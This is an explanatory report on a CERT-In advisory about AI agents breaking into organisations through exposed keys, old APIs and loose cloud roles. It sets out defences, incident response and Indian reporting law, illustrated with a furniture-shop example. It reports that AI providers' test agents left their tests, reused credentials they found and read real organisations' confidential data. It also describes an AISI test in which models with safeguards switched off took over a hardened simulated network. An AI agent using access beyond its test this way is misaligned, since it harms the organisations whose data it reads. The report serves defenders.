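CERT-In also said that the campaign's multi-agent operations ran in parallel for hours to days. This is probably compatible with an impact within a few hours, since an operation might include two days of searching before the first access or cover several victims in turn. CERT-In added that running in parallel was consistent with the tools' "documented multi-agent capability", so it may have relied on what the tools can do as well as on what it observed.

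CERT-In's advisory didn't describe how the agents divided the work. Ten agents could search one company's network together and perhaps finish sooner, or each could take a different company so that the attackers reach more victims in the same time. A criminal gang could do either by recruiting more people, but recruits take time to train and want a share of the money, whereas another copy of an agent costs only the computing it uses.

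CERT-In's account of the test incidents contains no timings, so it doesn't show how quickly an agent found a key. Kanchwala's article nevertheless says, when explaining how the agents under test got in, that agents exploited gaps faster and at greater scale than human attackers. The layout of the advisory may have caused the confusion, because CERT-In put the campaign's timings under the same heading, about "machine speed", as the test agents' reuse of a credential. Kanchwala does link the fall from days to hours to the criminals, as does the PTI report in The New Indian Express, which keeps the tests and the criminals' attacks separate throughout.

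### What the British agency found

CERT-In described the root weaknesses in all the recent incidents as conventional. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took much the same view in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post by three of its staff published on 24 November 2026. The post is about attackers who use "agentic offensive frameworks", the same general kind of toolkit that CERT-In found in the criminal campaign.

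Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Compared with people working without them, the tools were faster, searched more thoroughly, adjusted at once after a failure and cost little to run. The NCSC said an agent can now find a forgotten key or an unprotected API in minutes, and both examples closely match items on CERT-In's list.

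The agencies have similar kinds of evidence. CERT-In had the providers' disclosures and its own forensic work and threat hunting, while the NCSC had incident reports from organisations in several sectors. Neither said how many cases there were or how often attackers used each weakness. Their agreement still has some value as evidence because they looked at different victims, although the attackers may have used the same few tools.

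Both agencies can study only the intrusions that somebody found. If an agent got in through a previously unknown flaw and left unnoticed, neither account would include the intrusion. This probably biases both accounts towards familiar weaknesses, though it's hard to say by how much. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's own casework and customer data, is a little more cautious than either agency. It found that AI was speeding up familiar operations and called the evidence of entirely new types of attack "limited rather than absent".

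The NCSC said attacks with these frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until somebody builds stealthier ones, according to Martin. CERT-In, however, said the affected organisations could not detect the access on their own. Both could be right, because an agent that tries hundreds of ways in leaves a trail of failed attempts, while one with a working key may leave almost none. Organisations can also miss an obvious trail if nobody is monitoring the system.

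It is also unclear how far AI has increased the total number of attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which could happen without a rise in the total if criminals who would have attacked anyway switched to AI tools. In the longer term, according to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

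### Are the old defences enough?

Conventional defences may not be enough against an AI agent, even when the weaknesses it exploits are conventional, because those defences have always depended partly on attackers having limited time. Most organisations fix the flaws that attackers are likely to use and tolerate the rest, but an agent that can search continuously and at little expense can make the remaining flaws usable.

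An attack is worth making, roughly, when the chance of success multiplied by the takings exceeds the cost. Suppose a skilled person would need 40 hours, at $100 an hour, to exploit an obscure flaw in the furniture shop's old ordering system, with a 50% chance of getting $2,000. The attack would cost $4,000 for expected takings of $1,000, so the shop is fairly safe. If an agent can do the same work for $200, the attack becomes worthwhile even though the flaw hasn't changed.

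This shows that organisations need to be more thorough, but not that the old defences have stopped working. The shop could still find and fix the flaw, or switch off the old system. It is harder to tell whether an agent can get into a network whose owners have already done most of this work.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published evidence on this question on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The NCSC helped review the network's security design, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI asked three OpenAI models to take administrative control of the fictional company's research systems without login credentials for them. It had switched off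 the safeguards that would normally restrict such work.

The run counts below come from KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026), and the times and costs from Zorz.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

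The two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. No model had completed AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. The costs suggest that $200 is a plausible figure for the attack on the furniture shop.

This result casts serious doubt on whether following good practice will keep an agent out. But AISI didn't test a large part of conventional defence, because the network had automatic protection but no security team watching or responding. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took more than five hours, so a team would have had some time to act if it had noticed the intrusion.

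Several other conditions made the task easier. A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, an important set of Windows protections was off, and the systems lacked the latest security fixes. Some differences from a real company made the task harder. Zero Energy had no real users and none of the old accounts and abandoned projects that real networks collect, so the models were less likely to find a forgotten key. It also had no cloud services, so it is a poor guide to the cloud weaknesses on CERT-In's list.

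GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but it was one of the two OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face's live systems in July, as Kanchwala reported. The other was an unreleased model that may have been more capable, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, it suggests that a model can cause trouble in a real network even if it can't beat a carefully defended one.

*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (Haigh, 2026), written for the NCSC on the day AISI published its results, says that progress in the most capable models changes the risks for all organisations. KBY Technologies reported that the post warned against treating the test as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The NCSC thought such attacks would probably be detectable. It also thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British organisations'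 networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. It expects openly available models to reach a similar level during 2027, which would give criminals like those in CERT-In's campaign access to these abilities.

Defenders can use AI too, but David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief who co-wrote the November post, thinks attackers can use it more freely for now. An attacker's agent can check whether a break-in worked, but a defender's agent often has no clear sign of success. Martin's September article also gives Chismon's example of a defensive change that blocks something the business needs, causing the disruption it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each important step, which takes time that a four-hour attack may not allow.

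Chismon's advice was to keep improving security "the traditional way" in the meantime. That seems right for the organisations in the test incidents, where the agents used exposed keys and settings. An organisation that has dealt with its exposed keys, broad permissions and old APIs is much better protected, but it may also need somebody who can notice an agent and shut it out within a few hours, including on a Saturday night.

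## What did CERT-In tell organisations to fix?

CERT-In told organisations to find and replace their exposed credentials, shut down APIs and accounts they no longer need, and narrow the permissions on their cloud roles. It also told them to apply the general defences in its May Blueprint. Little of this advice is new, and a small company could probably follow the most urgent parts in a few days. The Blueprint's deadlines for fixing software flaws would be much harder to meet.

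CERT-In wrote that attackers in the criminal campaign returned within days, and on a larger scale, to victims that had "remediated incompletely". It did not say how many victims this happened to, what they had left open, or whether attackers also returned to victims that had fixed everything, so it's unclear how much a full repair would have helped. Still, an attacker with a working key can keep using it after the victim fixes other weaknesses.

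### Matching the steps to the weaknesses

The Hacker News gives the fullest account of the steps. The measures for management interfaces and middleware in the table below come from CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026).

| Weakness | What CERT-In recommends | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed credentials | Search for them, replace them, remove them from the history and confirm the fix from outside; scan every new commit | Credentials that the search doesn't recognise |
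| Exposed connection settings | Search configuration files | Addresses that outsiders have already copied |
| Old, unused and test APIs | Keep a full list of APIs and shut down the ones not in use | Old APIs that a customer or supplier still needs |
| Permissive cloud roles | Apply least privilege and test what anonymous users can do | Access that the program really needs |
| Payment keys in plain text | Keep credentials out of code, configuration files and databases | An intruder who takes over the server that uses the key |
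| Exposed management interfaces | Require multi-factor authentication and secure remote access (Blueprint) | Flaws in the login page itself |
| Unpatched middleware | Install fixes by a deadline (Blueprint) | Flaws that the maker hasn't fixed yet |

Kanchwala, citing the technology site Digit, adds that businesses should remove unused applications. This can fix several weaknesses at once, because an old application may have its own API, cloud role and stored passwords, though someone still has to cancel the passwords separately.

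### Searching for exposed credentials

CERT-In's list of places to search covers source code, commit history, configuration files, cloud storage and the apps that customers install. It also includes the variables in CI/CD systems, which automatically test and release a company's software. These variables often hold powerful credentials because the system has to install new software on live servers.

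Scanning software looks for keys in a known format, as GitHub's push protection does. Many scanners also look for text that seems random, because computer-generated keys lack the letter patterns of English words such as "delivery". If the scanner is too sensitive, it flags harmless identifiers and developers start to ignore it. If it isn't sensitive enough, it misses passwords that people made up, which look more like words.

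An organisation can catch some of these by listing every database and outside service that its programs log in to, then checking where each program gets its password. This is slower than running a scanner, but it can find passwords that don't look like passwords.

CERT-In also recommends scanning every commit and every build, the finished version of a program that a company installs on its servers or sends to customers. Builds need their own scan because the release system may insert a key while assembling a phone app. The key then reaches every customer without ever having been in the code.

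CERT-In told organisations to keep privileged keys out of their apps. Instead, the app sends its request to the company's server, which checks the request and uses the key. A customer who inspects the app's code then finds no key, although a server that checks requests poorly might still carry out any request the app sends.

### Repairing the leaked password

In the furniture shop example, Meera put the database password in public code on Monday and deleted it on Tuesday. Suppose her colleague Arjun carries out the whole repair on Friday.

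| Time | What Arjun does | Does the leaked password open the database? | Do delivery emails go out? | Is the password in the shop's public history? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Cancels the old password | No | No | Yes |
| 10:05 | Creates a new password | No | No | Yes |
| 10:30 | Checks what else used the old one | No | No | Yes |
| 11:00 | Puts the new one in a protected store and connects Meera's program to it | No | Yes | Yes |
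| 14:00 | Finishes cleaning the history | No | Yes | No |

Arjun cancels the old password first because it is the only step on the list that keeps strangers out. If he had started by cleaning the history, which takes three hours, the database would have stayed open until 13:00. If he had cleaned the history but never cancelled the password, the database would have stayed open indefinitely to anyone with an earlier copy of the history, such as the delivery firm.

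To cancel the old password, Arjun has to change it and close the existing database connections. Many databases check a password only when a connection opens, so a stranger who is already connected may stay connected after the change.

The drawback is that Meera's program stops working for an hour. In a routine rotation, the administrator avoids this by creating the new credential and moving every program over to it before cancelling the old one. That is sensible when nobody else has the old credential, but after a leak it gives a stranger more time in the database. Preventing that matters more than sending emails about sofas on time. A lender with a leaked payment key has a harder choice, because cancelling the key may stop all its loan payments. Taking ten minutes to prepare a replacement first might be reasonable, but taking a weekend would not be.

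Arjun then checks the database's login records for other programs that used the old password and finds a stock report that the warehouse runs every night. He may still miss a program that runs only once a month. If he does, it will fail on the first of the month, and somebody will be tempted to restore the old password. Giving each program its own account would reduce this problem in future, because Arjun could cancel one program's password without stopping the others.

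The new password goes into a protected store, a service that releases keys only to approved programs. Cloud providers can confirm the identity of the server running Meera's program, so the program can retrieve the database password without a password in its code. An attacker who takes over that server can usually retrieve the database password too.

Cleaning the history matters less once the old password no longer works, but CERT-In still recommends it. Otherwise, a scanner will keep reporting the old password, and a real leak could be missed among those reports. The old password may also show how the shop makes up its passwords, so an attacker could guess the new one if only the number at the end has changed.

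CERT-In's last step is to confirm the fix from outside. Arjun can try the old password from a computer that isn't on the shop's network, and download a fresh copy of the repository to make sure the password is gone. The first check would catch a mistake such as changing the password on the shop's test database but not on the live one. Neither check can show whether a stranger got in between Monday and Friday, which takes an investigation.

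### Closing old APIs and narrowing roles

CERT-In asks organisations to list all their APIs, because they can't shut down one they have forgotten. The developers' records will miss some, so it helps to compare them with the web addresses that the company's servers respond to. The Blueprint calls this sort of work attack surface monitoring and recommends doing it continuously.

The hard part is finding out who still uses an old API. The furniture shop could check a month of traffic, then switch the API off for an hour on a quiet morning to see who complains. If the delivery firm complains, the shop can turn it back on and agree with the firm on a date to close it. Until then, the shop can at least give the old version the same login checks as the new one.

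Roles are easier to narrow after a program has run for a while. Large cloud providers can show which permissions a role has used recently, and the organisation can remove the rest. It should check for rare tasks first, because a program that prepares the annual accounts may otherwise break in April. Removing unused permissions also doesn't help with those that a program uses but shouldn't, such as a photo program written to read every folder.

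CERT-In's advice to test anonymous access applies especially to rented backends, because a developer logged in as an administrator can't see whether the access rules are too open. To check, the developer can make the app's usual requests without logging in, then again as an ordinary customer, and see which records come back. This takes minutes and would have revealed the broad anonymous access that CERT-In found.

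### Keeping logs and watching them

None of the organisations in the test incidents noticed the agents, so they also needed a way to detect misuse of a valid credential. CERT-In's Blueprint recommends collecting logs in one place and monitoring cloud accounts, APIs and user behaviour for anything unusual.

Meera's program normally reads about 40 customer records a day, so the shop could set an alarm at 200. An agent that copied the whole database of 6,000 customers at once would trigger it. An intruder could avoid the alarm by taking 40 records a day, but would then need 150 days to read everything. The alarm therefore limits how fast someone can take the data unnoticed, which gives the shop more time to find the leak some other way.

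The Hacker News noted that CERT-In published no indicators of compromise, which are traces of a particular attacker, such as the internet addresses it used. Without a list of these to check against its old logs, a company has to work out for itself which logins look odd.

It can only do this if it still has the logs. Dhanam Online's *AI cyber threat alert* reported that CERT-In told organisations to keep logs "as per regulatory norms" and to flag unusual activity patterns. CERT-In's binding 2022 Directions require organisations to keep logs for 180 days, twice the 90 days that Mandiant describes as standard. An Indian company that followed the Directions would still have its logs from May if an AI provider contacted it in September.

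Security executives added advice about companies' own AI agents. Atul Arya, who runs the technology firm Blackstraw, told Business Standard that an agent doing anything "consequential or irreversible" needs a human in the loop. That is sensible for agents a company controls, but it wouldn't have helped here because the agents CERT-In described belonged to somebody else.

### The Blueprint's deadlines

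CERT-In published the Blueprint on 25 May 2026, almost five months before the October advisory. It includes a table of "indicative" deadlines for fixing vulnerabilities.

| What the organisation has found | When CERT-In expects action |
|---|---|
| A flaw that attackers are known to exploit, on internet-facing and the most important systems | Contain it immediately; patch, mitigate or remove the exposure within 12 hours where feasible |
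| A critical flaw exposed to the outside | Within 1 day |
| A flaw that attackers are known to exploit, on internal systems | Within 1 day, unless the organisation has put other protections in place and documented them |
| A critical internal flaw on high-value systems | Within 3 days |
| A high-severity flaw | Within 5 days, depending on the risk |
| A flaw with no patch | Use temporary measures, such as isolating the system or turning off the affected feature |

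No row in the table covers exposed credentials, so a company could meet every deadline and still have a working database password in its public code. Elsewhere in the Blueprint, CERT-In recommends "secrets management" (storing and replacing credentials safely), access reviews and revoking credentials during an incident, but sets no deadline for any of them. This is a strange gap, given that CERT-In's October advisory reported AI agents exploiting exposed credentials.

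The closest fit in the table for a leaked password is the one-day deadline for critical flaws exposed to the outside, because cancelling the password could fairly be called "remove exposure". On that reading, the furniture shop should have cancelled Meera's password by Wednesday, a day after she noticed it, and was two days late. But a company may never apply the table to a password, because CERT-In suggests ranking flaws with a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and a scoring system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each one. Both cover published software flaws, so a password that Meera made up would not appear in either.

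A leaked credential should have a shorter deadline than a software flaw. A company can usually cancel a credential itself in minutes, but to fix a flaw it has to wait for the software maker's patch and test it. Delay is also more dangerous with a leaked credential, because a stranger needs little skill to use a working password.

Shorter deadlines help. Suppose an attacker finds a given weakness once every ten days on average, at random times. The chance that this happens before the fix is about 5% if the fix takes 12 hours, 10% if it takes a day, 39% if it takes five days and 95% if it takes a month. At that rate, most of the benefit comes from abandoning the monthly schedule, and going from one day to 12 hours adds much less. But the ten days are a guess. If an attacker found the weakness twice a day on average, going from one day to 12 hours would cut the chance from 86% to 63%, a bigger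 reduction than going from a month to a day.

A 12-hour deadline won't stop an attack that has already begun and takes only a few hours, as in the criminal campaign. The Hacker News also described a case Google's threat intelligence group reported in September, in which attackers used AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign from a cloud system they had broken into. They collected thousands of other organisations' credentials in under six hours. Those organisations would have needed monitoring or narrow permissions to limit the harm.

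### Are the deadlines realistic?

The law firm Khaitan & Co described the deadlines as "aggressive" but did not argue that they were wrong. The firm wrote in *CERT-In's AI Cybersecurity Blueprint* (2026) that organisations would have to significantly improve how they manage vulnerabilities if the government turned the deadlines into regulation.

Patching quickly carries risks because a patch can break things. A bank that installs a fix on its payment system within 12 hours has little time to test it, and a failed update could stop customers' payments just as an attack could. Waiting is probably riskier than patching quickly if criminals are already using the flaw on internet-facing systems, but it may well not be if the flaw is on an internal system that few people can reach.

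CERT-In doesn't seem to have published a reply to such objections, but it anticipated them in part. It asks organisations to meet the 12-hour deadline only "where feasible", and for most of the other deadlines it accepts measures short of a patch. For example, an organisation can block outside access to a system immediately and test the patch over the next few days. CERT-In also lists proportionality among the Blueprint's principles and tells organisations to protect critical systems first.

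Press accounts made the deadlines sound stricter than they are. The Hacker News wrote in May that the guidelines were "requiring" organisations to patch within 12 hours, though it included the qualifier "feasible". Khaitan & Co pointed out that the Blueprint isn't binding, but advised organisations to treat it as a sign of what regulators will expect.

The one-day deadline should not have surprised organisations, because an earlier CERT-In alert, apparently the April advisory, had already asked them to patch critical vulnerabilities within 24 hours, according to Dhanam Online.

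### What small firms can manage

A furniture shop can't do everything in the Blueprint, which runs to 38 pages and sets out 71 numbered areas of work, not counting the deadlines or the chapter on AI systems. These areas include threat hunting, simulated attacks and a security operations centre, which is a team that watches for intrusions. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, even without holiday cover, and the shop may have just one part-time contractor.

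If somebody announces a serious flaw at 7 p.m. on a Friday, the 12 hours end at 7 a.m. on Saturday, probably before the contractor has read about it. The shop's best option is to need fewer urgent repairs, by turning on automatic updates and renting services whose providers install the patches. It could also agree in advance that the contractor may take the old ordering system offline at short notice. This counts as removing the exposure, and the shop would lose only a few orders.

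CERT-In has separate guidance for smaller businesses, including a document of 15 "elemental" controls for micro, small and medium enterprises. The alert that Dhanam Online reported also advised them to update software regularly, use strong passwords and multi-factor authentication, secure their Wi-Fi, train employees and avoid unverified AI tools.

This list is affordable, but it wouldn't have protected Meera's database. Anyone who finds a password in public code can use it, however strong it is, and multi-factor authentication rarely covers a program's login. Updates would help with neglected middleware. Small firms that write or commission their own software also need the October steps.

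Most of those steps take little money or time. Free scanners exist for code repositories, and cancelling a password is free, though it causes some interruption. Arjun's repair took four hours, three of them spent on the history, which could have waited until the following week. Narrowing the cloud roles might take the contractor a few days.

Many small firms have no one like Arjun. An agency built their website, and the keys may be in the agency's repository, where the firm can't search for them. The Blueprint recommends vendor assessments and security terms in contracts, but a shop with five employees has little power to insist on either. It can at least ask the agency which credentials open its systems, where they are stored and who would cancel them outside working hours.

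## What should an organisation do once it learns of unauthorised access?

An organisation that learns of unauthorised access should cancel the credential the intruder used, save its logs and find out how far the intruder got. It must also report to CERT-In within six hours. Kanchwala reported that CERT-In advised organisations in October to treat their systems as compromised once they confirm unauthorised access, until forensic checks clear them, though this advice isn't binding.

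### Treating a system as compromised

Under CERT-In's advice, an organisation that learns of unauthorised access treats the system as compromised, meaning that the intruder may control it or have altered it. Until an investigator finds good reason to think otherwise, the organisation assumes that the intruder copied every password stored on the system and may have changed its programs, accounts and backups.

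The organisation can disconnect the affected system without switching everything off. For example, if an intruder has got into a furniture shop's old ordering system, the shop can disconnect that system from the others and keep selling sofas through its website, as long as the website doesn't depend on the old system.

Some repairs destroy evidence, so the order matters. The organisation can cancel a password straight away because doing so leaves the logs intact. Wiping a server removes anything the intruder installed, but also the traces of what they did, so an investigator copies the disk and the logs first. In a May note on CERT-In's April advisory, the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) advised organisations to choose legal and forensic firms in advance, on terms that let them start immediately. Otherwise, contract negotiations may delay the response.

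### What forensic checks look for

The investigator first uses the login records to work out when the intruder began using the credential, which may be long before the reported access, and then finds out what the intruder read.

The organisation should next check for changes the intruder may have made, such as adding an account, creating a second key, widening a role's permissions or setting a program to run later. Any of these could let the intruder back in after the organisation changes the original password.

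The investigator also lists every credential in the files the intruder opened, then repeats the checks on each system those credentials give access to. An investigation that starts with one leaked key can therefore end up covering most of a company.

Comparing records from several systems works only if their clocks agree. If the database's clock is 20 minutes slow, a login with a stolen password can appear to come before the theft. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) require organisations in India to synchronise their clocks with official time sources.

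Forensic checks can't rule out other unauthorised activity. A clean log is good evidence only if it covers the whole period and the intruder couldn't edit it. If the logs are missing, it is safer to rebuild the system from a copy made before the exposure and replace every credential on it.

### What an AI provider's notice leaves open

An AI provider can record each command its agent issued and each reply the agent received, so it may well know more about what the agent did than the affected organisation does. But those records cover only that provider's agents. Other people, including criminals, could have found the same exposed credential and used it without telling the organisation. The provider's review may also have missed some of its own runs, because agents in the test incidents used the same credential in separate operations.

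Suppose the key for the furniture shop's photo program leaked in April, and its role lets it read every file in the shop's cloud storage. At 4 p.m. on Thursday 15 October, an AI provider emails the shop to say that an agent under test used the key on 1 May and read 12 files. Arjun searches the storage logs for any use of the key from outside the shop's server.

| Date of access | Files read | Did the provider mention it? |
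|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 12 | Yes |
| 3 June | The same 12 | No |
| 20 August | 4,000, including a backup of the customer database | No |

The June visit may have been another run of the same provider's agent, and Arjun can ask the provider. In August, somebody appears to have copied everything. If Arjun had relied on the email, he would have concluded that a test agent had read 12 files and nothing worse had happened.

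One of the first things to do is copy the logs to a separate place. If the shop deletes its logs after 180 days, the entries for 1 May disappear on 28 October, 13 days after the email arrives.

Arjun should also check that the email is genuine by contacting the provider through its website, because a fake breach notice could trick an administrator into handing over a password. He can cancel the photo key without waiting for a reply.

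### What an incomplete repair looks like

According to CERT-In's October advisory, the criminals returned "within days, at greater scale" to victims whose repairs were incomplete. CERT-In was describing attacks that had already happened, as PTI correctly reported in The New Indian Express. Kanchwala instead presented this as a warning that organisations which leave gaps "could" face repeated attacks.

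CERT-In did not define "greater scale", which could mean more systems, more data or more money. One plausible explanation is that the first intrusion makes the second easier. Attackers who have already explored a network know where the valuable records are and may have collected several credentials. With agents, they can return and try each one with little effort. The second attackers may also be different people, since another gang with the same tools could find a weakness that is still open.

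In the shop's case, suppose Arjun replaces the photo program's key on Thursday evening and does nothing else. The August intruder read every stored file, and two of them contained other credentials.

| What the August intruder has | Does replacing the photo key deal with it? | What else the shop must do |
|---|---|---|
| The photo program's key | Yes | Nothing |
| The shop's payment key, from a configuration file | No | Cancel it with the payment company |
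| A password for the old ordering system, from a backup | No | Change it, or switch the system off |
| A new account that the intruder created on the ordering system | No | Find the account and delete it |
| A copy of the customer database | No | Warn customers, since the shop can't get the data back |

The new account is the easiest item to miss. Even if Arjun replaced all three credentials, the intruder could still use it to log in to the ordering system, and Arjun would find it only by checking that system for changes. He also needs to look for other copies of the files, because restoring a backup from before the repair could bring back the old password or the intruder's account.

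Phone apps create a similar problem. In a vulnerability note on 4 November, CERT-In reported that Tata Motors' iRA apps, which let car owners check their vehicles and send them commands, contained hard-coded keys and service account credentials. Releasing a version without them would not fully fix this, because the keys in the old version would keep working until the company cancelled them. CERT-In did not connect this case to AI agents.

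### What is compulsory

Section 70B of the Information Technology Act lets CERT-In issue advisories and guidelines, and separately give directions that organisations must obey. The October document is an advisory, and its Critical rating describes the danger without adding legal force. A company therefore doesn't break the law merely by ignoring the advice.

Ignoring the October advisory could still count against a company later. The law firm Khaitan & Co argued that CERT-In's April advisory "effectively establishes a new standard of care for incident response". On that view, a court or regulator might ask whether a company had done what the agency recommended. This is one firm's opinion, but the same reasoning would apply to the October advisory.

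CERT-In's 2022 Directions are binding.

| Step | Compulsory in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Report a listed type of incident to CERT-In within six hours | Yes |
| Keep logs of all computer systems for a rolling 180 days, in India | Yes |
| Give CERT-In the logs with the incident report, or when it orders them | Yes |
| Take a particular action that CERT-In orders after an incident | Yes |
| Treat systems as compromised until forensic checks clear them | No, this is advice |
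| Replace exposed credentials and close old APIs | No, unless CERT-In orders it |

The six hours start when the organisation notices the incident or someone tells it about the incident. An organisation that learns in October of an intrusion in May therefore still has six hours to report it. The furniture shop received the provider's email at 4 p.m., so its report is due by 10 p.m. Arjun can't delay it for the forensic checks, which might take weeks.

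According to CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022*, an organisation may report what it knows at the time and send the rest within a reasonable period. The agency also explained that the duty to report overrides confidentiality clauses in contracts, and that the rules cover sole proprietors as well as companies. Small businesses are therefore not exempt, although some may not have heard of the rule.

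An organisation that fails to comply risks a fine, up to a year in prison for those responsible, or both. The maximum fine was 100,000 rupees when CERT-In wrote its answers, and Parliament raised it to 10 million rupees in 2023. CERT-In said it would use this power reasonably and where the failure was deliberate, so it probably would not penalise a shop owner for reporting two hours late.

### Does access by a test agent count?

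An organisation that learns a test agent has read its confidential records almost certainly has to report it. CERT-In defines a cyber security incident as a real or suspected event that violates a security policy and results in, among other things, unauthorised access. This definition applies regardless of what the intruder intended or whether the intruder was a person. The Directions list "Unauthorised access of IT systems/data" among the incidents that organisations must report, alongside data breaches and data leaks.

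An organisation could argue that the six-hour rule doesn't cover a minor case. In its answers, CERT-In limits the rule to data breaches and leaks, severe incidents on public infrastructure, large-scale or frequent intrusions, and incidents that affect people's safety. If an agent opened one folder and saw only sofa photos already on the shop's website, the shop could say that none of these applied. The organisations in the test incidents couldn't make that argument, because the agents read personal data and confidential material. An organisation that finds an exposed key and no sign that anyone used it has found only a vulnerability, and CERT-In said in the same answers that reporting a vulnerability on its own wasn't mandatory.

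Published legal commentary supports a broad reading, though none of it seems to deal with AI agents being tested. Nishith Desai Associates' *Technology Law Analysis* on the 2022 Directions concluded that essentially every type of cyber breach had become reportable, however minor. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, puts AI-related cybersecurity incidents under the six-hour rule.

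The organisation must report the incident to CERT-In itself, even if the AI provider has already done so. Any entity that notices an incident has this duty and can't transfer it by contract. The law firm Linklaters expected this to produce several reports of the same incident and suggested that CERT-In might want them. In the Indian cases, a second report would be useful because the provider knows what its agent did, while the organisation can find out who else used the key.

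CERT-In called the providers' disclosures "voluntary", which is slightly at odds with a rule that covers any entity that notices an incident. It may have meant only that the providers came forward without being asked.

### Telling the people whose data was read

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act will require organisations to report a personal data breach to the people affected and to the regulator, the Data Protection Board, which has existed since 2025. The government is introducing the Act in three phases over 18 months, and its substantive provisions take effect in May 2027, according to the law firm AZB & Partners' guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

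On that timetable, the organisations in the test incidents had to tell CERT-In within hours but had no duty under the new Act to tell their customers. A lender or an insurer may have to do more because, according to Chambers, regulators in finance, securities, insurance and power have their own reporting rules. A contract may also require a company to inform its business customers.

The furniture shop should tell its customers anyway. Somebody has their names, addresses and orders, and could phone them pretending to be the delivery firm and ask for a payment. A customer who knows about the breach is more likely to hang up.

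### The planned audit and the AI auditing guidelines

A week after the advisory, Business Standard's *Govt plans cyber audit as digital fault lines emerge amid security breaches* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government was likely to hold a high-level review and audit meeting to assess the damage to Indian companies from a run of security problems. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or led to an audit.

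The expected agenda had two subjects besides the AI agents. One was a set of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. CERT-In told companies to install fixes for them. The other was a leak of private keys for certificates from eMudhra, a Bengaluru company whose certificates help browsers confirm that a website is genuine. CERT-In attributed the leak to keys generated with too little randomness, which made them insecure from the start. Neither problem came from a password left in public code, and Business Standard did not report that AI agents had caused either one.

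A senior official told the newspaper that some organisations, especially smaller ones, stored credentials in plain text and that most passwords were still the defaults set at installation. This matches CERT-In's list of weaknesses, but the official gave no figures and was speaking about all the recent incidents together.

On 4 November, CERT-In published guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems. Organisations should classify each system as low, moderate, high or critical risk, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). The classification depends on factors such as how independently the AI makes decisions, how sensitive the data is and whether the organisation could reverse the harm. Audits cover nine areas, including governance, data privacy and the management of risks from AI models.

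Only some of these steps are clearly binding, although Business Standard described them as things that companies "must" do. The guidelines repeat the six-hour deadline and the 180-day rule for logs, which were already binding under the 2022 Directions. The rest has no clear legal force. According to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026), CERT-In did not say which legal provision the guidelines came under, when they would apply or what would happen to organisations that didn't follow them. It did say that small firms and startups get no exemption for high-risk and critical systems.

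The guidelines probably wouldn't have prevented the October incidents, because they cover only the AI systems an organisation runs itself. An auditor who examined only the furniture shop's customer-service chatbot would have no reason to open the repository containing Meera's password.

A general security audit would be more likely to find the password. By January 2026, CERT-In had approved 231 organisations to do such audits, but PIB reported that most of the audits in 2025 were in banking and finance, power and energy, and transport. A small retailer that wants one will usually have to arrange and pay for it itself.

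## What did CERT-In ask of AI developers?

CERT-In asked AI developers and research teams to keep the agents they test away from real systems, and to promptly tell CERT-In and the affected organisation if an agent reaches one. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their testing since July 2026, when each disclosed that its models had entered other organisations' live systems. Outsiders still depend largely on the companies to find and report such incidents.

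### The recommendations

Kanchwala lists seven measures, and the furniture shop example shows what each is meant to prevent. On 1 May, an AI provider's agent used the leaked key for the shop's photo program to read 12 files. Suppose the provider had built a practice shop with invented customers to test whether the agent could break in, but the agent went outside the test onto the internet and found the real shop's key.

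| What CERT-In asked developers to do | What it would have changed |
|---|---|
| Keep test environments separate from live systems | The practice shop has no connection to anyone's real systems |
| Restrict network access | The agent can reach only approved addresses, and the real shop's storage isn't one of them |
| Use fake credentials in tests | The keys that the provider gives the agent open nothing real |
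| Give each run its own short-lived identity | The provider can tell which run read the files, and that run's own access soon expires |
| Keep tamper-resistant logs | The agent can't erase or alter the record |
| Block reuse of third-party credentials | The agent may find the shop's key but can't log in with it |
| Notify the affected organisation and CERT-In promptly | Arjun hears about the leaked key in May instead of October |

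Fake credentials mainly protect the systems of the developer and its partners. A developer in a hurry might give a test agent a real cloud key because it is already set up, and an agent that goes beyond its task could then use that key on real data. Fake keys also make logs easier to check, because if they all start with the same few letters, any key that doesn't must have come from outside the test.

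A short-lived identity is a temporary account for a single run. If 500 runs share one account, the logs may not show which run read the shop's files. Developers also need to block third-party credentials, because the shop's key belongs to the shop and keeps working after the run's own identity expires.

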